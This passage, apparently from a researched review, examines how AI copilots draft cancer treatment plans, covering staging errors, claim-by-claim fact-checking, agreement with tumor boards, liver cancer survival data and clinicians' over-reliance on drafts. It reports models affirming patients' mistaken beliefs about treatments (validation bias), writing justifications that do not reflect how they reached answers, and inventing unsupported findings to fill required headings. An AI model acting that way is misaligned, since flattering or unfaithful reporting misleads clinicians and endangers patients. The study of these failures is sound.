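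The researchers excluded cases with too little diagnostic information, including 87 in Munich, so the results provide little evidence of how the agent handles a patient like Alder, whose HER2 test is pending. In the Heidelberg trial, the agent worked from briefings that physicians had prepared for the board. A mistake in a briefing could have led both the agent and the board to the same wrong plan, and the researchers would have counted that as agreement. According to DKFZ's *New AI system provides treatment recommendations for complex blood cancers*, the team is preparing a clinical trial to find out whether the agent improves care and long-term outcomes.

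Adding search tools does not always improve a draft, because the model has to search for the right things and pick out the reliable results. Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, compared seven designs on 72 real cases from a Brazilian clinic, scoring each draft by the share of available points it earned. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about 0.05 higher, reaching 0.59 and 0.58, with a design in which the model created its own helper agents, searched the literature and checked the result. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, fell from about 0.41 to 0.36 when it was given a tool for searching medical papers.

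### Plans that depend on the next result

All of these systems can propose a treatment before the relevant facts are known. A conditional strategy instead gives the next step for each possible result. Before Alder's second HER2 test came back, her strategy might have been to start with drugs if the result was positive, operate first if it was negative, and repeat the test before choosing if the laboratory had no result.

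*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes plans in this form. The software generates three distinct treatment options and two variations, and lists standard care separately for comparison. For each option, it records who is eligible, what evidence supports or limits it, and what to do if it fails. It then reviews the options for contraindications, irreversible harm and practical obstacles, and keeps, repairs or removes each one. Finally, it lists the checks that could change the plan, with a next step if the result confirms an assumption, refutes it or leaves it open.

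One case involved a 68-year-old whose lung cancer appeared to have returned after surgery. The patient also had interstitial lung disease, which scars or inflames the lungs, and needed continuous oxygen. Radiotherapy might control the tumor, but it could permanently damage the lungs. The software ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, kept more intensive treatment as a conditional option, and listed gentler palliative radiotherapy or supportive care as the fallback. The plan called for a low-risk biopsy, scans and a lung assessment. If the results were inconclusive, the plan was to stay with the cautious option and reassess.

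To test the software, 250 physicians each wrote plans for nine of 40 cases: three unaided, three with retrieved reference material and three with the conditional strategies. An expert panel had set out what a good plan for each case should contain. On a scale of 0 to 100, the plans averaged 53 unaided, 61 with the reference material and 66 with the strategies. The reference material came from the same knowledge base as the strategies, so the five-point difference between them suggests that the way the software organized the information also helped.

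The score has weaknesses, though. AI models did the grading, and when the researchers deleted relevant content from plans, the score rose in 15 of 36 tests. The software's developers had already used all the cases in development or evaluation. The conditions can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues changed key facts in 48 scenarios to see whether the plans changed correctly. Thirteen met every requirement, 23 needed a clinician's review and 12 had a clear gap, most often in what had to happen first, the order of treatment or the fallback. A conditional plan gives a clinician more to check, but it shows which assumptions the treatment depends on.

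### Checking a draft claim by claim

Software can also improve a draft by checking it before a clinician reads it. Vladika and colleagues split each answer into its smallest checkable claims, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". For each claim, their program retrieves the seven closest guideline passages and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. The program rewrites false claims and checks them again, up to three times, then puts the corrected claims back into the answer.

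Medically trained reviewers judged the results on three sets of cancer questions:

| | Prostate questions used to tune the system | New prostate and breast questions | Questions from real tumor board cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 78% | 47% | 44% |
| Flagged claims that really were false | 66% | 100% | 97% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 12% | 40% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 6% |

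On the tumor board questions, the program missed 56% of the false claims. It caught only about a quarter of the hallucinations. It rarely raised a false alarm, so a flag was worth acting on, but the absence of a flag was much less reliable. The model was GPT-4o from November 2024, and newer ones may do better. On the prostate questions, a smaller medical model called MedGemma caught 83% of its own false claims. The whole process uses about ten times as much computing as writing the first answer.

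The gain from fact-checking over retrieval alone looks smaller on a standard test. Domres, Vladika and colleagues found in *Development and Validation of a Fact-Checking Algorithm* that fact-checking raised the score from 26 to 27.5 for breast cancer and from 27.5 to 30 for lung cancer, and did not change it for prostate cancer. Almeida and colleagues also added a fact-checker to one of their designs. By their published category scores, it raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from about 0.52 to 0.58. But a weak checker can replace good advice with bad, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 0.47 to 0.41 with the fact-checker added.

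Claim-by-claim checking also misses omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to check. After a fact-checker had processed ten drafts, an oncologist reviewed them for Almeida and colleagues and found 75 errors, 12 of which were missing recommendations.

The same review shows that citation errors have changed. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman, 2025) found that 17% of the articles cited by an early system built on Llama 2 did not exist. Of the 75 errors in the newer drafts, only two were invented references, while 12 were real references that did not support the claim. A doctor can catch an invented article with a quick search but has to read a real one to see whether it supports the claim. The oncologist took an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes per case to verify everything.

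### How a misread lymph node becomes a well-cited plan

Even if every citation is accurate, the plan can be for the wrong disease. Alder's tumor is small and has not spread. Suppose her record also contains a CT report, from a scan for a cough, with the line "Enlarged mediastinal nodes, biopsy-proven sarcoidosis, unchanged since 2021." Mediastinal nodes lie between the lungs, and sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that can enlarge them. It is not cancer. The copilot misreads the line, and the mistake passes through the chain:

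1. The language model records "cancer in mediastinal nodes, confirmed by biopsy".
2. Breast cancer in those nodes counts as distant spread, so the software assigns stage IV, correctly applying the staging rule to a false fact.
3. Retrieval returns the guideline pages for stage IV, hormone-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer.
4. The model proposes hormone therapy with a CDK4/6 inhibitor, a drug that slows cell division, to control the disease for as long as possible. It leaves out the surgery that could cure her.
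5. The copilot attaches a current guideline passage to each recommendation, and every passage supports the treatment for stage IV disease.

The citations cannot reveal the mistake because guidelines recommend care for patients with a given disease, and whether Alder has that disease must be checked against her record. A doctor who opens every guideline citation will find that it matches the draft. A fact-checker that searches only guidelines will correctly mark the statement about CDK4/6 inhibitors as true, but it will find no passage to test the statement that Alder's cancer has spread. A conditional strategy might include a biopsy to confirm the spread, but the summary already lists one.

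Researchers have seen models misread a patient's record and carry the mistake into later steps. *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data* tested an early ChatGPT on pathology reports and examined 56 cases in which it labeled stage II cancers as stage III. In 22, the model had misread the tumor or the lymph nodes and carried the mistake into the stage. In the other 34, it applied the wrong staging rule. *When AI joins the table* describes a sarcoma case in which a model wrongly assumed that the patient had already had surgery and therefore recommended postoperative radiotherapy. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a model mistook a biopsy for surgery that had left cancer behind.

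Not every staging error ruins the plan. In *ChatGPT versus DeepSeek in head and neck cancer staging and treatment planning*, two older models got the stage wrong in about 40% of 50 cases, yet reviewers judged none of their treatment answers entirely incorrect, perhaps because neighboring stages often share treatments. Newer models also stage more accurately. *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports* found that ChatGPT 5 did better than junior radiologists. But a plan depends on many facts. If errors occurred at random at the UCSF study's 1.3% rate of valid corrections, and nobody corrected them first, about 12% of plans that rely on ten extracted facts would start from at least one wrong fact.

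A doctor can catch Alder's error by tracing her stage back to the CT report. Some designs make this easier. *TumorBoard* stores the facts its agents infer separately from fixed links to the original records, which the agents cannot alter. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a lung cancer system that stores the extracted facts, the computed stage, the chosen treatment scenario and the final text separately, so that a reviewer can find the step that failed. In Alder's case, the reviewer would have to open the source for the first entry, even though the later steps all look correct.

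## How often drafted plans are wrong

To find out how often drafts are wrong, researchers have to score unedited drafts against an answer key. The UCSF edit rates do not measure the full error rate, because they include only the errors that the reviewing physician noticed. Some researchers list what a good answer must contain for each patient and score the draft against that list. Many more compare the draft with a tumor board's decision, which takes less work but gives weaker evidence of whether the draft was right.

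The error rate depends heavily on the task. Models usually identify the cancer correctly but often get its stage wrong. Their treatment plans range from poor to very good.

### One cancer from workup to follow-up

Nasopharyngeal cancer grows behind the nose, and doctors treat it mainly with radiotherapy. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 language models on the records of 405 patients with this cancer at two hospitals in Guangzhou. They divided care into six phases and chose 941 decision points. At each one, they gave the model only what the doctors could have known at the time and asked it a question about that phase, such as what stage the cancer had reached.

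Three specialists wrote templates for what a good answer needs in each phase. A model helped to fill in each patient's facts, and the specialists reviewed the resulting 17,688 criteria, about 19 per decision point. The criteria measure five things:

- **Decision quality:** whether the judgment or proposed action is right.
- **Evidence grounding:** whether the answer uses the key findings in the record.
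- **Status determination:** whether the answer describes the patient's present condition correctly and recognizes when the evidence is insufficient.
- **Evidence faithfulness:** whether the answer avoids claims that the record does not support.
- **Safety adherence:** whether the answer respects contraindications and other safety limits.

Decision quality scores run from 0 to 100. An answer earns full credit for each criterion it meets and, on some criteria, half credit for a partial answer. It earns nothing for an omission and loses half a criterion's credit for an error. Suppose a staging question has four criteria: the extent of the tumor, the lymph nodes, distant spread and the overall stage. A model that misjudges the lymph nodes may well get the overall stage wrong too. If it does, it earns 50 points for the two correct answers and loses 25 for the two errors, for a score of 25. It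 would have scored 50 if it had left out both wrong answers.

| Phase | Best decision score | Decisions omitted, all models | Decisions wrong, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workup | 96.7 (GPT-5.1) | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 94.7 (GPT-5.1) | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 56.0 (Gemini 3.1) | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 94.3 (GPT-5.1) | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects | 83.9 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 16.6% | 7.1% |
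| Follow-up | 82.0 (GPT-5.1) | 30.4% | 1.0% |

The best model at staging scored slightly lower than the worst model at diagnosis, which got 56.8. Diagnosis is easier because a pathology report usually states the answer. To stage the cancer, a model must determine from the scan reports which structures the tumor has invaded and which lymph nodes contain cancer, and then apply the staging rules. The models misjudged invasion, treated nonspecific nodes as cancerous and combined the categories wrongly. Ruth Alder's misread mediastinal nodes would be an error of this kind. The scoring widens the gap because it penalizes errors more than omissions and can count one misjudged category twice. The 48.2% figure, however, counts wrong answers before any penalty.

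The models' workup plans rarely included anything wrong. They usually listed the biopsy and scans but left out hepatitis B screening, organ function tests, or hearing and dental checks before radiotherapy. A doctor who checks such a plan line by line will find almost nothing to correct, even though a third of what the patient needs may be missing. Follow-up plans had the same weakness.

Treatment scores ranged from 32.4 to about 94, depending on the model. Wrong treatment decisions were uncommon. More often, a plan had a sensible overall strategy but lacked a component, such as chemotherapy alongside radiotherapy or an adjustment for a patient who would tolerate treatment poorly.

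The percentages in the table pool all 30 models, including 24 that ran on the researchers' own computers, many of them small. GPT-5.1 omitted only 1.9% of workup decisions and 0.8% of treatment decisions, but it got 29.4% of staging decisions wrong, and Gemini 3.1 got 27.9% wrong. Stronger models therefore seem to avoid most omissions but still often get staging wrong. The weaker models still matter because a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own machines may choose one of them.

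High average scores can also hide unsafe plans. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B averaged 84.7 for treatment decisions and 95.1 for safety, yet 26.6% of its treatment answers broke at least one safety requirement. Each case has several such requirements, so a model can meet nearly all of them overall and still break at least one in about a quarter of cases.

A language model marked the answers. It agreed with three physicians on 80.1% of the criteria they checked, nearly as often as the physicians agreed with one another (84.0%). The bigger limitations are that the benchmark covers only one cancer, whose staging depends on the intricate anatomy at the base of the skull, and that the researchers deliberately added rarer situations. They also report no scores for doctors answering the same questions. The results show where drafts tend to fail, but they don't measure how often drafts are wrong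 or cause harm in ordinary practice.

### Broad requests and checklists

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on the same cases with two other prompt wordings, and graded the answers against the same criteria. The broad version asked only for the patient's current status and the next step. The checklist version listed what the answer should cover, which for staging meant each category with its evidence, the overall stage, and the staging system used.

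With the broad request, average decision quality fell in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. Workup was affected most, with 88% of scores falling. In one case, a model left out the biopsy, the search for distant spread and routine blood tests. It had included all three when asked specifically about workup, so missing medical knowledge does not explain the omissions. Some of the drop comes from the scoring, though. A model that names one sensible next step has arguably answered the broad question, but it loses points for everything else on the scoring list.

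The checklist raised decision quality in 28 of the 30 models, by a median of 2.2 points across all 30. But faithfulness to the record fell in 28 models, and safety fell in 19. This is likely because a model required to fill in every heading will do so even where the record has no answer. One checklist response about side effects added a useful grading of the patient's mouth sores. But it also stated that the patient had an inflamed esophagus, which nobody had confirmed, and advised interrupting radiotherapy without establishing that the treatment was still under way.

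A doctor who types a quick question into a general chatbot is making the broad request. A purpose-built copilot has an advantage even when it uses the same underlying model, because its developer can write and test a more specific request in advance and allow "not in the record" as an entry under every heading.

### Wrong premises and first impressions

A request can also contain a mistaken belief. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, tested how 14 models respond to such requests. They used a factorial design, testing every combination of three factors: whether the treatment was established or alternative, whether the user spoke for or against it, and whether the user's five messages arrived in one conversation or separately. Only a few words differed between the versions for and against a treatment, such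 as "effective" and "ineffective", so any difference in the answers should come from the user's slant.

When the user's slant contradicted the evidence, 14.4% of conversations were unsafe, compared with 5.1% when it agreed with the evidence. Kouzy and colleagues call this validation bias, the tendency to affirm a mistaken belief instead of correcting it. The effect was clearest for alternative treatments, where 15.4% of conversations were unsafe when the user promoted the treatment and 1.6% when the user doubted it. For established treatments, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Answers were safer when all five messages came in one conversation, where the model could refer to its earlier answers.

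These rates do not carry over to drafted treatment plans. The messages were written as if by patients, and the last one was a request for promotional text for a blog. Promotional content appeared in 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure, and no oncologist would ask a copilot for it. The researchers ran the tests between March and September 2025, and results varied widely by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each had one unsafe conversation in about 120, while a small version of DeepSeek R1 had 14 in 38.

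The same copilot can give a safe or an unsafe answer depending on what the user seems to believe. Suppose Alder's surgeon writes "HER2-negative, please plan surgery" while the second test is still pending. A good copilot would point out that the record contains no such result. One with a strong validation bias might write the plan as requested, and the surgeon would take it as confirmation.

Models can also go wrong by giving too much weight to one fact in the record. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer questions about 40 notes on breast and pancreatic cancer and about the notes of 24 patients with prostate cancer. Two reviewers looked for the first wrong step in GPT-4's written reasoning. They classified the errors by analogy with the biases of human doctors. Anchoring meant relying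 too heavily on a single piece of information. Confirmation bias meant not checking whether a piece of information was appropriate for the answer.

The error rate is 23.1% in the paper's abstract but 19.7% in its discussion. The lower figure may cover only the prostate notes, since the rate for the other notes was 27.4%. Most errors were faulty reasoning rather than misunderstood questions or invented facts. They occurred even when the question only required a fact from the note. Recommendations based on faulty reasoning departed from NCCN guidelines more often, and clinicians who did not know how the reviewers had classified the recommendations rated these as worse for patients. Anchoring, confirmation bias and neglect of relevant information were especially common in the potentially harmful recommendations.

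The names of these biases describe the model's written reasoning, which may not show how it reached its answer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research in which models wrote plausible justifications for answers that depended on something else. Faulty written reasoning is still linked to bad recommendations, so a reviewer can treat a gap in the reasoning as a warning.

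GPT-4 is an old model, but newer ones make similar mistakes. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a patient who was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, two drugs that can prevent infections in people with weak immune systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred from these drugs that the patient had HIV and kept returning to Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. But the patient was HIV-negative and took the drugs because of an earlier transplant. The correct diagnosis was a lymphoma that had come back.

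Training models to reason longer may not remove the problem. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with versions built for reasoning and found that reasoning did not protect against these biases. Both models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so this is weak evidence about current copilots.

### Why agreement with a tumor board is not correctness

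Most studies of drafted plans measure concordance, or how often the copilot agrees with the board, as the Watson studies did. But boards make mistakes, and a copilot that agrees with a mistaken board is wrong too. Suppose each of 100 patients has exactly one right plan, the board finds it for 90 of them, and the copilot agrees with the board in 85 cases. If the board's ten mistakes are all among those 85, the copilot is right for only 75 patients. If the copilot disagrees with all ten mistakes and has the right plan each time, it is right for 95. A copilot with 85% concordance could therefore be clearly worse than the board or somewhat better.

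Many patients have several acceptable plans, so a disagreement may not be an error. Concordance also gives every disagreement the same weight. If one copilot proposes an equivalent hormone drug for a patient and another leaves out the operation that could cure the same patient, each has one discordant case. A copilot with 98% concordance could still be dangerous if the other 2% of its plans contain fatal errors.

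One study suggests that boards are an imperfect standard. *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) covers 100 consecutive cases from a hospital in Split, Croatia. Two lung cancer specialists from other hospitals graded the board's decisions and two models' recommendations, without labels showing their source. On a five-point scale, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 in the first 50 cases and 4.79 in the rest, while the board averaged 4.14 and 4.34.

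The comparison favors the model because its score averages separate grades for scans, pathology and treatment, whereas the board received a single overall grade. The closest equivalent for the model is its grade for overall usefulness, which was 4.82 in the first half and 4.50 in the second. On that measure, its lead in the second half shrinks to 0.16 points. The graders may also have recognized the model's answers by their structure. Still, they clearly did not consider the board's decisions the best possible.

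ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a study in Hyderabad, India, in which a tumour board and ChatGPT assessed the same 106 cases in parallel. ChatGPT ran on either GPT-4 or GPT-5, so the results cover two models. The board's and ChatGPT's answers to the main question matched fully in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. They matched most on whether to aim for a cure, and less on which drugs to give and which further tests to order.

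Where ChatGPT and the board agreed only in part, the assessors preferred ChatGPT's recommendation more often, in about 21 cases to the board's 14 (calculated from the percentages). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, but these cases still show why partial agreement is a poor measure of error. If the assessors were right, scoring ChatGPT against the board's recommendations marked it down in some cases where its plan was better.

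Studies are more informative when they rate safety separately from agreement with the tumor board. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 300 patients at a hospital in Ankara. Gemini 2.5 received the US National Cancer Institute's colorectal guidelines with each case. MedGemma 27B, a medical model run on the hospital's own computer, received no guidelines. Two senior board members rated each recommendation for agreement with the board and for safety.

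Gemini agreed fully with the board in 81.7% of cases, and the reviewers rated 83.7% of its recommendations as safe. The drafts for the remaining patients, about 49 of 300, were potentially risky or harmful. Disagreement was more common for recurrent and stage IV cancer and for decisions about surgery. MedGemma did considerably worse, although the lack of guidelines may explain much of the gap.

The researchers also ran MedGemma at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. At the higher temperature, full agreement rose from 57.0% to 62.3%, but the share of safe recommendations barely changed, from 62.3% to 62.7%. A developer who tuned the model only for agreement would have seen an improvement that did almost nothing for safety. The reviewers who rated safety sat on the board whose decisions served as the answer key. They did not know which model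 had written each draft, but they may have been inclined to see departures from their board's practice as risky.

### Agreement and survival in liver cancer

Judging drafted plans by patients' survival, rather than by agreement with doctors, avoids assuming that the doctors were right. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, tried this with 13,614 Korean patients diagnosed between 2008 and 2020 with the most common form of liver cancer. For each patient, the researchers gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 a table of clinical facts and the guidelines from the time of diagnosis, and asked for one treatment. They then compared the answers with the treatments the patients had received.

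The models matched the actual treatment in only 31.1%, 32.7% and 26.8% of cases, respectively. The registry had no detailed imaging data, so the models' input did not include where in the liver a tumor lay or whether a surgeon could remove it. *PHENO-RAG*, a liver cancer tool that extracts facts from clinical notes and retrieves guideline passages, matched doctors' choice of treatment 86.5% of the time. The rates for the same disease probably differ as much because of the information supplied and the definition of a match as because of the models.

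Among patients with early cancer, the death rate was 26% lower in those whose treatment matched ChatGPT's suggestion than in the others (hazard ratio 0.743, 95% confidence interval 0.665 to 0.831). In advanced cancer, the death rate was 65% higher in the matched group (1.650, 1.523 to 1.787). In the intermediate stage, the two groups' death rates were nearly the same (1.008). Results for the other two models followed the same pattern in early and advanced disease.

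Doctors chose the treatments in the study, and no patient received one because a model had suggested it. The doctors based their choices partly on how well each patient's liver was working, which the models gave less weight. The study therefore doesn't show that doctors should follow ChatGPT in early disease and ignore it in advanced disease.

ChatGPT often recommended surgery for early disease. Doctors tended to operate on patients with good liver function and to choose less demanding treatments for those with poor function. The patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation were therefore healthier to begin with. Their albumin, a protein the liver makes, averaged 4.08 grams per deciliter, compared with 3.78 in the others. They would probably have lived longer whatever ChatGPT recommended.

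In advanced disease, the same habit had the opposite effect. The models tended to recommend drugs that act throughout the body, or supportive care. Doctors often treated the tumor directly when the liver still worked well and the cancer had not spread far, so these patients counted as mismatches. Patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's suggestion were much sicker at the start, and 62.4% of them had cancer outside the liver, compared with 23.7% of the rest.

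When Yang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, the results moved toward no effect. For ChatGPT, the ratio went from 0.626 to 0.743 in early-stage disease and from 2.271 to 1.650 in advanced-stage disease. Another adjustment method gave 0.847 and 1.513. Frailty, tumor position and the patient's wishes also influence both treatment and survival, but the registry did not record them, and they could account for much of the remaining difference. A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning which doctors see the model's draft and comparing how their patients fare.

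### The newest models

In 2023, Chen, Kann and colleagues found that about a third of ChatGPT's answers on cancer treatment included advice that departed from NCCN guidelines. They tested GPT-3.5, so the result is out of date, and there are still few figures for the models of late 2026.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a test of nine models, released between June 2025 and April 2026, on 2,005 decision points from NCCN guidelines and colorectal cancer cases. Failures were sorted into 14 types by fixed rules, without using a language model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the seven more cautious models, without scoring higher overall. The researchers describe these two as tuned for decisiveness. A hospital that compared only total scores would miss this difference, and might even prefer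 the more decisive drafts because they are easier to act on.

Models also show weaknesses on longer, more realistic cases. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tested 14 models on 611 cases from public recordings of tumor board meetings, having them either answer as one of the specialists or simulate the whole meeting. The models' answers had clinically significant flaws, and their conclusions often differed from the board's. Boards that post their meetings on YouTube may not be typical, and a language model did the grading. But the oncologist who checked breast cancer drafts by hand for Almeida and colleagues also found incorrect recommendations, outdated claims and overconfident statements, even from systems that had scored well on the benchmark.

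The French trial BEACON (NCT07739121) should provide the first careful comparison of several recent models with tumor boards. Tundra Space's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations* reproduces the trial's registration. The Paris public hospital group is submitting 100 invented cases, covering five groups of cancers, to tumor boards and to six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two boards assess each case independently.

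BEACON divides each recommendation into five parts: the aim of treatment, surgery, radiotherapy, drugs, and further tests. Two recommendations score 2 on a part if they select the same options, 1 if they share at least one, and 0 if they share none. The researchers will compare each model with each board, and the two boards with each other. If the boards average 1.5 against each other and a model also averages 1.5 against them, the model disagrees with the boards no more than they disagree with each other. When the boards differ, the researchers treat the question as open, and a panel that does not know who wrote each recommendation reviews the disagreement. The researchers will also count the recommendations that could cause serious harm, even if overall agreement is high.

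BEACON was still recruiting in October 2026 and should finish in March 2027. Its models work without guidelines, web access or other tools, so the results will apply to the models alone, not to the copilots that companies build on them.

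## How often clinicians accept a wrong draft

A wrong draft harms a patient only if the reviewing clinician accepts it. In one simulation, 20 primary care doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts they reviewed. In another experiment, physicians who had already found the right answer gave it up in about a third of the cases where a language model offered a wrong one. Neither study involved cancer treatment plans, so any estimate of how often clinicians accept a wrong one has to be extrapolated from similar tasks.

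### Why a reviewer misses an error

Alder's draft plan proposes surgery first because it lists her as HER2-negative before her second test is back. Her surgeon reads the draft before opening the record. People who see an answer first tend to adjust it instead of working out their own, which psychologists call anchoring. The surgeon is likely to check that surgery suits a HER2-negative tumor of this size, which it does, but may never ask whether the tumor is HER2-negative.

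*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either a human expert or an AI. The advice lowered their accuracy by about the same amount under both labels.

A model's draft also often lacks the signs of doubt that an unsure colleague would leave, such as "HER2 neg?" in the notes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. That is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluency worsens automation bias.

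Checking a draft also takes effort. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but a clinician checking a treatment plan has to search the record and repeat much of the reasoning behind the plan. The oncologist who verified breast cancer drafts for Almeida and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half per case. A surgeon with a full clinic will not spend that long, and people skip such checks most often when they already have a lot to think about.

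Finally, the draft affects what the reviewer considers, so anything it leaves out, such as Alder's heart scan, is easy to miss. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the readers could see the whole image both times, and the missing mark seems to have been enough to make them overlook cancers they could otherwise find.

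### Adoption and resistance

A clinician can misuse advice by following it when it is wrong or by ignoring it when it is right. Two rates separate these failures:

> Adoption rate = cases where the clinician switches to the copilot's correct answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was wrong unaided and the copilot was right

> Resistance rate = cases where the clinician keeps the correct answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was right unaided and the copilot was wrong

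A clinician who accepted every draft would have an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, and one who ignored the copilot would have the reverse. Ideally, both rates would be close to 100%.

Denominators matter when comparing studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. The 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The resistance rate counts only cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, so it cannot be calculated from the 7%. The experts switched from a wrong judgment to a right one 29 times, so changing their minds did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it appeared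 to make the resulting errors larger.

Both rates also require clinicians' unaided answers. In routine use, a copilot normally shows its draft before the clinician answers, so a hospital cannot calculate them from its records of accepted and edited drafts.

### How citations affect reliance

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a dermatology study led from the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg. They took 320 multiple-choice questions from public collections of medical test questions, with extra weight on diagnosis and treatment. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. Twenty of the physicians had practiced for at least ten years after residency.

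For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval system built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and the passages it cited. Physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors, and the physicians never learned which answers were wrong.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts imply this breakdown:

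| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, CORA right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

The adoption rate was 110 out of 171, or 64.3% (95% confidence interval 56.9% to 71.4%). The resistance rate was 31 out of 48, or 64.6% (51.0% to 78.4%). Physicians therefore did not follow CORA blindly, but they gave up a correct first answer about one time in three when CORA was wrong. When both CORA and the physician were wrong at first, no physician reached the right answer on the second try. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers, including the wrong ones.

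The rates changed sharply with the physician's opinion of the citations:

| Did the physician think any citation supported CORA's answer? | Adoption rate | Resistance rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |
| Yes | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

On average, the citations were a useful guide to whether CORA was right. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But a doctor who checks less carefully whenever a citation looks right will tend to miss the errors that come with plausible citations. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. Alder's imagined stage IV plan, in which every guideline passage fitted a disease she did not have, would be hard to reject for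 the same reason.

The figures on resistance are imprecise because they rest on only 23 and 25 decisions. The confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The study also does not prove that the citations caused the difference, since physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its citations more generously. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with good, merely relevant and contradictory evidence. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain because no comparison group looked at each question a second time without CORA, and some physicians might have corrected themselves anyway.

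The resistance rate could well be lower for treatment plans. These physicians had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, but a clinician who opens a finished draft may not have formed one yet. The draft will also contain many more claims than one multiple-choice answer.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers who wait for a model to make mistakes get few cases to study, so many plant the errors themselves. The best-known example, from 2023, predates clinical copilots. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from a new AI product, though Sánchez explains that the suggestions were simulated. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced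 readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

A newer simulation suggests that experience can give stronger protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had one version with a sensible estimate and another with a wrong one, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

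Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. In the cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 23 of 25 decisions (92%) to 12 of 25 (48%). Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had completed a breast imaging rotation, scored 90.7% with sensible estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

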